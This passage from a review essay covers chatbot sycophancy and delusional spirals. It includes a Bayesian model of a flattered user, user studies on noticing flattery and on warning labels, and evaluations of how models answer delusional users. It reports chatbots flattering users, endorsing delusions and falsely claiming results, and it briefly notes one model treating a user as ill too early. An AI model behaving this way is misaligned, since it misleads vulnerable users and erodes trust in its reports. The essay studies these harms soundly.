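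$$0.64p + 0.16(1-p) = 0.16 + 0.48p$$

At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.40, the same as with an honest chatbot. It passes 0.5 when $p$ is about 0.71. When $p$ is lower than that, the facts Ruth hears still tend to bring her back to the truth, but when $p$ is higher, the facts, though all true, tend to take her further into error.

Her starting belief therefore matters a great deal. This table gives the chance that a naive Ruth ever becomes 99% sure of the theory, with no limit on the number of rounds:

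| Initial belief in the theory | Honest chatbot | Chatbot that always flatters with true facts |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 77% | 2.6% | 57% |

All three versions of Ruth reason equally well. Someone who has believed for years that plants respond to speech is in much more danger than someone equally intelligent who has just thought of it. The tipping point is higher when the chatbot flatters less. It is about 92% if the chatbot flatters half the time, and there is no tipping point if it flatters less than about 42% of the time.

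### How much perfect discounting would help

Suppose Ruth knows that the chatbot flatters half the time and may invent facts. She says that the radio works, and the chatbot agrees. It would agree 80% of the time if she were right and 70% of the time if she were wrong, so its agreement should multiply her odds by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. She would need 35 such replies in a row to become 99% sure, where a naive user needs 12. But if the chatbot disagrees, she should give the reply its full weight, because the chatbot doesn't disagree when it is flattering her. A user who discounts all replies equally will therefore give too little weight to disagreements, which are the most useful replies.

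In the simulations, the informed user has to work out for herself how often the chatbot flatters her. Heavy flattery is easy to detect, because the chatbot agrees with her when she says a radio works and again when she says it doesn't. Moderate flattery is harder to tell from honest evidence. Chandra and colleagues suspect that flattery is even harder to detect when the chatbot uses only true facts, which would explain why informed users spiralled more often with the factual flatterer than with the one that made things up. An informed user who is nearly convinced almost always states the same opinion, so she rarely gives the chatbot a chance to contradict itself, which makes its flattery harder to detect.

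An informed user's remaining risk is small. Suppose there are 10,000 informed users, half with a true theory and half with a false one. If they understand the chatbot correctly, at most 1% of those who become 99% sure of their theory will be wrong. No more than 5,000 can be rightly sure, so no more than about 50 can be wrongly sure. That is 1% of the users with a false theory, whereas a naive user's risk can reach 50%. The 1% limit is an average over all the sycophancy rates the informed users thought possible, and their risk could be higher at some rates.

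The paper's title is accurate but easy to misread, because the naive user is ideal only in her arithmetic. She is badly wrong about the chatbot, and correcting that mistake removes most of the danger. Chandra and colleagues emphasise the risk that remains, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people". Companies therefore have good reason not to rely on warnings, but skepticism can still help an individual user.

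When flattery is heavy, even an informed user who discounts it perfectly learns to ignore the chatbot and stays at about 50% confidence, where she began. Skepticism about the source can stop a false belief from growing, but it can't show her that the belief is false. A man who was already 90% sure of his theory when he opened the app could discount every word of praise and still be 90% sure.

### What the model leaves out

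Chandra and colleagues describe their ideal user as an upper bound on how robust people can be, but this holds only for people who get all their evidence from the chatbot. The simulated Ruth can't grow two trays of seedlings or ask a botanist. A real person who does either could easily outperform her, even if they reason less well.

The claim in the model also never changes. Ruth can become more confident that the radio works, but the chatbot can't turn her remark into a general theory of plant consciousness, the way ChatGPT turned a comment about pi into a new mathematics for Allan Brooks. The model leaves out affection, lost sleep and the pleasure of being called a genius. The programmers made its informed user discount flattery automatically, so the simulation can't show whether telling people about flattery would change how they respond to it.

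Real chatbots may also be more informative than the simulated ones. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a measurably sycophantic chatbot made people's decisions more accurate as well as more confident. They add that flattery could do more harm on subjects tied to a person's identity, and a theory that someone believes proves their genius is surely one of those.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) accepts that sycophancy can distort beliefs but objects that most accounts of sycophancy treat the danger as mainly a matter of belief. If this is right, a user could doubt everything a chatbot tells him and still come to depend on it for company. The chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected give this some support, since all 19 users expressed friendship toward the chatbot.

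### Extensions of the model

Other researchers have already built on this work. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, complain that earlier models explain the shift from doubt to conviction by heuristic arguments and case studies. They replace the separate rounds with a continuous equation. In its simplest form, where the user has no initial leaning,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ax - 2r \sinh x$$

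Here $x$ is the log-odds the user assigns to the false belief, $r$ measures the pull back toward being undecided, and $a$ is the strength of the feedback, which is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user loves flattery. When $x$ is small, $\sinh x$ is close to $x$, so the right-hand side is roughly $(a - 2r)x$. A slight leaning fades if $a$ is below $2r$ and grows if $a$ is above it.

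This implies that partly discounting the flattery could be enough. When $r$ is 0.5, the threshold is 1. If the chatbot's echo has a strength of 2 and the user's love of flattery is 0.8, the feedback is $2 \times 0.8 = 1.6$, and a small leaning grows. Halving the user's love of flattery lowers the feedback to 0.8, and the leaning fades. But Ghosh and colleagues represent awareness of flattery as a low love of flattery, which assumes that people stop enjoying a compliment once they recognize it as flattery.

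Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, adds a friend who talks to the user afterwards and assumes she is an ordinary honest source. At a high sycophancy rate, knowing about the flattery cut the user's own delusion rate from about 45% to nearly zero, but she still passed on 85 to 95% as much distortion to her friend as a naive user did. Konigsberg's explanation is that the user's mild, hedged opinions don't put the friend on guard. Some of this distortion is missing knowledge, because the comparison is with a friend whose source learned the truth from an honest chatbot, while a user who has learned to ignore a flatterer has nothing useful to pass on. Still, the result suggests that a sensible-sounding friend may not be an independent check on what a chatbot said.

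The closest test on people is the number-rule experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, which had 557 participants. It is based on the theory that a person who sees only data chosen to fit her current guess will grow more confident without getting nearer to the truth. Ordinary chatbots, with no instruction to flatter, reduced discovery of the rule and inflated confidence about as much as chatbots told to be sycophantic. A user who watches only for obvious flattery could therefore still be misled.

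### Who notices

People can't discount flattery they don't notice. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), 24 students new to machine learning each repaired two faulty programs, one with a chatbot that went along with their misconceptions and the other with a chatbot that corrected them. The students spent more time following bad advice and performed worse with the agreeable chatbot.

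Afterwards, the researchers asked whether the students had noticed any difference between the two chatbots. Only seven described a difference in agreement. Five mentioned something else, such as formatting, and twelve had noticed nothing. They rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable. Several blamed themselves for the poor results, thinking they had asked the agreeable chatbot worse questions.

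Neither familiarity with the subject nor frequent chatbot use predicted which students noticed the flattery. But the agreeable chatbot damaged the accuracy of frequent users' beliefs much less than other students'. Perhaps habits such as asking for alternatives protected them even when they didn't notice the flattery. With only 24 students, the difference may also be chance.

Flattery is harder to recognise than most forms of manipulation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies to the same message, one neutral and one manipulative, and asked whether anything felt manipulative or deceptive. Participants noticed the manipulation in 91% of the replies that contained covert product recommendations but in only half of those with excessive flattery. Their self-rated understanding of AI had no clear relation to how much manipulation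 they noticed, which fits the case of the technically knowledgeable Ms. A.

The participants had an advantage over ordinary chatbot users because they saw a neutral reply next to the manipulative one. In one pair, a user said that he had stopped taking his medication and was on a spiritual path. One participant found the chatbot's praise heart-warming until she read the more careful reply, and then felt deceived.

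People may also watch for the wrong sign. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a version of GPT-4o that either came round to their view or stayed balanced, and either praised them or kept a neutral tone. They rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale:

| | With praise | Neutral tone |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 3.55 | 4.09 |
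| Stays balanced | 4.03 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot both agreed with people and praised them, they became suspicious. One participant compared it to a "yes man" and said people tend not to take yes men seriously. But participants found a neutral-toned chatbot more authentic when it agreed with them than when it gave both sides. One man whose chatbot agreed in a neutral tone doubted that it had been programmed to agree, and wrote, "I think I was making good points".

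The differences are about half a point or less, and the conversations did not change people's attitudes to self-driving cars overall. Even so, the differences suggest that a user who has learned that chatbots flatter may watch for gushing praise and miss quiet agreement. Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone did not affect how right people felt, so users most need to discount the agreement.

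### Noticing without discounting

Some people notice the flattery and accept it anyway. In the interviews by Shi and colleagues, participants preferred the manipulative reply in 57 of the 310 cases where they had recognised the manipulation (18%). In the excessive flattery scenario, where the chatbot gave a very flattering estimate of the user's IQ, the figure was 8 of 25 (32%). That percentage is uncertain because the paper counts only 17 people as having recognised the flattery. One participant didn't entirely believe the IQ estimate but still liked having it. Another said that flattery was "manipulating you, just not in a bad way".

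These people were judging invented conversations about someone else, and enjoying a compliment isn't the same as believing it. But in a spiral, enjoyment alone could do harm by keeping a person in the conversation. Torres and Brooks came to suspect their chatbots were flattering them, and Chandra and colleagues cite this as evidence that suspicion may not be enough to protect users. Suspicion may not help delusion-prone users either, if it is part of their paranoia.

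*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) seems to show the clearest gap between what people know and what they do. A hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They gave a first answer, consulted a chatbot and then gave a final one. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they had said. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question but could skip it after that.

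Of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed it on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the flattering chatbot. Many people therefore stopped relying on the flattering chatbot. But among those who never saw the correct answers, 16 followed it throughout, and 15 of them said afterwards that it was unreliable or inaccurate. Twelve said this was because it agreed with them.

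Carro's measure can't distinguish following the chatbot from ignoring it, because the chatbot always agreed, and a person who did either would keep their first answer. It therefore can't establish that those people saw through the chatbot and obeyed it anyway. As in the model, though, doubting the chatbot had a limited benefit, since people who doubted it were left with the answer they had started with, right or wrong.

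Participants' stated trust in chatbots fell significantly only if they had seen the correct answers, so discovering a mistake seems to have affected them more than suspecting flattery. Many also treated the flattery as a quirk of the version they had been given, and 38% said they would keep using chatbots under different conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT. Carro acknowledges that the flattery was heavily exaggerated, and subtler flattery would presumably have aroused less suspicion.

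### Do warnings work?

Warning labels would be a cheap way to tell every user that a chatbot flatters, and several legislative proposals include them. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested them on 2,610 people in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They reused the eight-turn live chat from Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but this time every participant got the chatbot that took their side. Some participants saw no label, while the others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout. The first said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second said that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

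The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The table gives the effects of the two sycophancy warnings in standard deviations, compared with no label:

| Outcome | Warning about sycophancy | Warning that also mentions harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| How objective it seemed | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
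| Willingness to make amends | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, warnings reduced people's feeling of being in the right by nearly as much as they reduced the chatbot's perceived objectivity, but only the drop in perceived objectivity was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For feeling in the right, the data are consistent with an improvement of up to about 0.20, so the result is inconclusive by their own standard. It is therefore weak support for their conclusion that warnings change what people think of the chatbot without reducing its influence.

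But any benefit was small. In the earlier live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to a validating chatbot felt roughly 0.6 standard deviations more in the right than those who talked to a critical one. The best estimate from the new trial is that a warning would remove about a seventh of that gap, or about a third on the most favourable reading. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a study by Marvel and Ju in which warnings did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic chatbots cause in political discussions.

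One possible reason is that the labels didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, and flattery may work through those feelings. Similarly, Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (2010) found that people who recognised a shop's compliments as a sales tactic discounted them in their considered opinion of the shop but still had a more favourable gut reaction to it. People may also accept that chatbots flatter users in general but think they deserved their own praise, and a banner shown to everyone doesn't identify which compliments are empty.

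Warnings worked much better in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change people's minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. Some participants first read a short notice that chatbots can be instructed to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. The notice cut the change in their attitudes by about 48%. Telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no significant further difference. The notice had no significant effect on their general trust in AI, so they seem to have become warier of this kind of conversation specifically.

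In that study, the chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's opinion. People who resist such a chatbot keep the view they wanted to keep anyway, while people who resist a flatterer have to give up a pleasing conclusion about themselves. This may be why a warning halved the influence of a chatbot that argued with people but did little against one that took their side. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the topic and the timing of the warning, and nobody has tested the same warning against both kinds of chatbot.

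None of these trials involved a grand idea or lasted longer than a single conversation. A banner that had little effect over eight turns might work better over three weeks if the user's doubts accumulate, or worse if he stops noticing it.

### Asking without telling

Users who know that chatbots flatter can also word their prompts to reduce it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Ask Don't Tell* reports that the phrasing of a prompt affects how sycophantic a chatbot is. A user who doesn't state an opinion gives the chatbot less to agree with. Brooks finally got a blunt answer from Gemini after he replaced his leading prompts with a neutral hypothetical.

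Suppose that Ruth tosses a coin before each message to decide whether to argue for the radio or against it, whatever she believes. With the settings used by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot that always flatters but uses only true facts will then support the theory with probability $0.5 \times 0.64 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 0.40$, as often as an honest one. Even if she were entirely naive about flattery, she would be no more likely to spiral than with an honest chatbot. If the chatbot can invent facts, the coin makes its replies uninformative, but they no longer favour what she already believes.

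For a real user, this would mean opening a new conversation and arguing sincerely that his discovery is wrong. Ghosh and colleagues recommend a similar test for sycophancy, in which the user starts several separate conversations while nearly undecided, leans slightly one way or the other in each, and checks whether the chatbot's evidence shifts to match. Several students in the study by Bo and colleagues had tried simpler countermeasures in daily life. Some kept asking "are you sure?", with little success. One had rewritten ChatGPT's standing instructions to put honesty ahead of validation, and found that "it doesn't work, they seem deeply programmed to validate".

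## Isolation and checks from outside the conversation

Finally, the idea that skepticism protects users assumes that a doubting user will check the chatbot's claims independently of the conversation. Allan Brooks checked more than 50 times, but he did so by asking the chatbot he doubted. Asking the same chatbot is free and takes seconds. Most better checks need another person, equipment or a few weeks, which makes them harder for someone cut off from other people.

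### What a yes is worth

A check is informative only if it tends to give different answers for true and false ideas. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot answers yes to "is this real?" for 95% of true ideas and 90% of false ones. Each yes multiplies the odds that the idea is true by 0.95/0.90. Five yeses, even if they were independent of one another, would multiply the odds by

$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.90}\right)^5 \approx 1.3$$

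Now take an expert who approves 80% of true ideas and 5% of false ones. A single yes from her multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{0.80}{0.05} = 16$$

If one in 1,000 theories of this kind is true, the chatbot's five yeses raise the chance that this one is true from 0.1% to 0.13%, and the expert's yes raises it to 1.6%. A yes from a second, independent expert would raise it to about 20%, so the theory would still probably be false.

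It would take 52 independent yeses from the chatbot to provide as much evidence as one from the expert, and Brooks collected about that many. His were not independent, because each answer came from a conversation that already contained the earlier ones, so the later yeses may have added almost no evidence. A no from this chatbot would be stronger evidence than a yes, because it answers no to 5% of true ideas and 10% of false ones, so one no halves the odds that an idea is true.

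The checks that people use differ in what they can catch, and a conversation can spoil any of them:

| Check | What it can catch | How the conversation can spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| The same chatbot | Little, unless it says no | Its earlier praise is part of the text it responds to |
| A fresh conversation | Errors that depend on the history | Leading wording, or saved memory |
| Another company's model | Some errors peculiar to the first model | Leading wording again |
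| A friend | Lost sleep, missed meals, odd behaviour | The friend sees only the chatbot's summary |
| An expert | Errors in the content | The chatbot drafts the letter, and nobody replies |
| An experiment | False predictions | The chatbot explains away a bad result |
| A formal proof checker | Gaps in a mathematical proof | The chatbot writes a theorem that means less than it seems to |

### Asking the same chatbot

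Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, tested how a conversation's history changes a chatbot's replies. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with a version of GPT-5. The team then sent five models a set of worrying messages from Lee, with either no earlier conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3.

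GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. When Lee wondered whether he was unwell, GPT-4o, with the full history, told him "we are on the right track". Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 instead intervened more to protect him when they had more of the history. Asking the same chatbot can therefore sometimes help, but the user can't easily tell which kind of chatbot he has. The study used only one reply for nearly every combination of model, history and message.

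Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations. They took 589 stretches of chat from 18 people who had reported psychological harm, gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages, and had it write the next reply. The percentages below show how often the replies did three things that would undermine a reality check:

| Who replied | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed grand significance | Dismissed counter-evidence |
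|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 85.4% | 81.8% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o, rerun | 36.7% | 45.1% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 49.1% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 33.3% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 6.7% | 0.2% |

The top row is a poor baseline because the researchers chose these stretches for their bad behaviour. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet it did much better when it answered the same messages again. The differences between the newer models are more informative, although the scoring was done by an OpenAI model, which may have given better scores to replies like its own. Even for GPT-5.4, each extra 100 messages of history raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, but had no clear effect on sycophancy.

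A chatbot can also help by sending the user elsewhere. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from an invented user who is isolated, short of sleep and slowly becoming psychotic. Four models never treated the messages as signs of possible illness, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so only on day 21. GPT-5.1 Instant recognised the problem on day 7 but never advised the user to take a break from the chatbot. The three Claude 4.5 models gave that advice on 23 to 28 of the 30 days.

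### A fresh conversation or a different model

Starting a new chat removes the history, but the user may still describe things the same way. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes a test by Elaine Shen and colleagues, who sent ChatGPT 79 single messages suggestive of psychosis and 79 ordinary ones. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version of ChatGPT had written them. The odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for the psychotic messages as for the ordinary ones with the free version, and nine times as high with GPT-5 Auto, then the standard paid version. The preprint, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, also reports an exploratory finding that grandiose messages drew worse replies than delusional ones. This may be because grand plans look more like ordinary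 ambition.

These tests took place in August 2025. The next month, *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) concluded that all current models could reinforce delusions. Models have since come to differ widely. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues had six models talk to simulated users with delusions. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 41% for Llama-3.3-70B and 53 to 61% for three smaller models that anyone can download. The choice of model mattered more than anything else the researchers varied.

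A model that rejected every strange idea would score perfectly on these tests but would be a poor check, because its rejections wouldn't help the user tell true ideas from false ones. None of the tests includes a surprising idea that is true, so they can't show how much a rejection from GPT-5.4 should lower anyone's confidence in an idea. Models do sometimes raise false alarms. Sterna and colleagues think that Claude Haiku 4.5 treated their invented user as ill too early, on day 3, when he had reported only mild oddities.

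*Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2025), gives detailed instructions for this kind of check. The user should write the idea up in a document and give it to a leading model he hasn't discussed it with, ideally from a new account, with memory and personalisation turned off. The prompt should not reveal that the work is his. He should decide how much weight to give the answer before he reads it, so that a bad answer is harder to dismiss. He shouldn't take a bad answer back to the first chatbot, which will probably tell him the criticism is wrong. He also shouldn't argue with the new one for long, because it may start to agree with him too once his messages reveal what he wants.

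Asking several companies' models helps less than it seems to, because they make many of the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more similar errors, so the problem may persist as models improve. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs, on a small set of questions, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models confidently make some of the same errors.

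If a fresh model approves 80% of true ideas and 20% of false ones, its approval multiplies the odds that an idea is true by 4. Approval from two independent models like this would multiply the odds by 16, as much as the expert's would. But if the second model approves 90% of the true ideas and 70% of the false ideas that the first approved, its approval multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, and the two approvals together multiply them by about 5. These studies used questions with known answers, and nobody has measured how much models' errors overlap on users' private theories.

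### Friends and experts

A friend who doesn't understand the theory can still check how the person is doing. Brooks's brother noticed that Brooks was barely eating, which no chatbot could see. A friend is less useful for judging the theory itself, particularly if he has seen only screenshots.

Not everyone turns to a friend. One person Yang and colleagues interviewed tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral.

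Experts are the best judges of a theory's content, but they rarely reply to strangers. Suppose they answer 5% of letters about true discoveries and 2% of letters about false ones. Silence then multiplies the odds that a discovery is true by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97, so it is almost no evidence either way. A user in a spiral may still treat it as strong evidence, for example that the experts feel threatened. Eggsyntax notes that scientists now receive an unprecedented number of claimed breakthroughs, which presumably makes them even less likely to answer.

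A commenter under that post suggests that users ask themselves whether they know the current state of the field, which they can do without a reply from anyone else. Someone who claims an advance in particle physics should be able to explain the existing theory and do its mathematics. The question would have been useful to Brooks, who had no training in mathematics, but it doesn't help a specialist who spirals within her own field.

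### Experiments and proof checkers

A properly designed experiment can contradict a user regardless of how he feels. If Ruth, the nursery owner, grows her two trays of tomato seedlings, one with a radio and one without, and they do equally well, she has good reason to doubt her theory. But a taller radio tray would be weak support for it, because one tray will usually be a little taller anyway. If the radio tray is taller 90% of the time when the theory is true and 50% of the time when it is false, one such result multiplies the odds that the theory is true by only 1.8.

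Ten pairs of trays would be much better. Suppose Ruth writes down in advance that she will count nine or more wins as a success. The chance of that is about 74% if her theory is true and 1.1% if it is false, so a success would multiply the odds that it is true by about 69, while a failure would cut them to roughly a quarter. She has to choose the rule beforehand because otherwise, after six wins, her chatbot could suggest that the other four trays were too close to the window. Eggsyntax recommends registering the prediction publicly for the same reason.

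Pure mathematics has no physical experiments to run, but it has formal proof checkers such as Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a special language. In November 2026 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that such a check goes well beyond what a journal would normally demand. A checker can also verify a proof before any expert has understood it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in one day that October, some with Lean certificates, when hardly anyone had yet understood a single one.

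Lean confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that it means what the user thinks it means. A chatbot could write a theorem named "encryption_is_broken" that states only that 2 + 2 = 4, and Lean would accept it. The user also has to run Lean himself, because a chatbot could claim that a proof had passed just as easily as ChatGPT told Brooks that it had cracked real encryption. Brooks's theory used precise terms in several loose senses, so an attempt to write it in Lean would probably have failed at the first definition, which would itself have been informative.

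### Why "chatbots can't make discoveries" no longer works

Users who believed that language models can't produce or verify new ideas used to have a much quicker check, since they could dismiss any breakthrough made with a chatbot without looking at it. Another commenter under eggsyntax's post held this belief and therefore doubted that the people the post describes exist.

Such a user would now reject some true results. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a way to find such a tree without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published one. Aaronson reports that they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, with minimal intellectual help from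 people. They then carefully verified, simplified and clarified the work. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), on the related problem of finding shortest routes, also credits OpenAI's models with help on some of its proofs, and comes with Lean files.

Relatives who tell a user that chatbots can't do this sort of thing are therefore wrong, and he can prove it to them. A flattering chatbot could also prove it to him by citing last month's algorithm, whereas ChatGPT had to cite people like Leonardo da Vinci to reassure Brooks.

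But the algorithm is very little evidence for a user's own theory. If chatbots helped with 1,000 real discoveries in a year and praised a million false ones, a theory picked at random from among them would have only about a 0.1% chance of being true. Khanna, Putterman and Song had a precise answer to a question that specialists had already asked, and they knew enough to check it. A user has to test his own result the same way, by stating exactly what it claims and checking whether it is true.

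### Loneliness and social ties

Isolation could contribute to a spiral by giving a person more time to spend with a chatbot, or by leaving them with nobody to contradict the chatbot. Most of the research is about the time people spend with chatbots.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores.

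However, the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, so someone having a bad month might both talk to ChatGPT more and grow lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across participants, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) repeats the researchers' warning that this may just reflect changes in the wider population. Participants averaged about five minutes of use a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, far less than the roughly 14 hours a day that Brooks averaged during his spiral.

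Among heavy users, impersonal topics, such as how history shaped technology, were associated with more emotional dependence than topics users chose themselves. People who use chatbots for ideas may therefore become attached even if they never discuss their feelings.

*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer, longer survey in which Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn questioned 2,149 adults in four English-speaking countries up to four times over 12 months. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for company and advice four months later, and people who used them more this way tended to feel more isolated four months later. With a broader measure of social connection, only the first link appeared. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory, and a survey can't rule out other causes.

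Loneliness probably leads some people to talk to chatbots more, and talking to them may make the loneliness worse. Neither study measured grand beliefs, so they don't show that lonely people escalate faster. They also measured how connected people feel, whereas a check requires someone who knows about the theory and is willing to say it is wrong. A man with many friends still lacks such a person if he hides his chatbot use from them, as people with more delusional ideas tend to do.

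### What ends the belief

Research on religious movements suggests that leaving is common. Eileen Barker followed more than 1,000 people who attended Unification Church workshops in the London area in 1979. About nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did had left within two years. If beliefs formed with a chatbot fade as often, many users will recover soon after an event that had little to do with their recovery, and they will think it was the cause.

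For *Leaving Cults* (1987), the sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had chosen to leave one of three controversial movements and 45 who had stayed. People tended to leave after spending time away from the group, forming a close relationship that competed with it, or becoming disappointed in its leaders or its progress in changing the world. None of these experiences is an argument against the doctrine. Time away seems to matter partly because members stop hearing the group's explanations every day.

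Chatbot users can take a break by putting down their phones, but they may have little else to do. One person Yang and colleagues interviewed described a break that involved starting "to do things that have nothing to do with technology". Another now says, "I was just wrong". A third has given up the belief but has no plans to stop using chatbots, because they help so much with productivity.

Brooks and Joe Alary fit Wright's account less well. Both were still deeply involved when an outside check showed them that their work had no substance. Their theories made testable claims, whereas a hired programmer could examine very little about a belief that a chatbot is secretly conscious. Outside checks may work best for supposed discoveries, and time away or a competing relationship may work best for beliefs about the chatbot itself, but nobody has compared the two approaches.

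The chatbot might sometimes end the belief too. Nicholls and colleagues found that the safer models often drew on their established relationship with Lee. They took responsibility for the earlier replies, which another model had written, so that he wouldn't feel betrayed when they stopped agreeing with him. A user who trusts nobody else might listen to a correction from the chatbot. But Lee was a researcher playing a part, so the study can't show whether a real user would accept the correction or look for a chatbot that still agreed with him.
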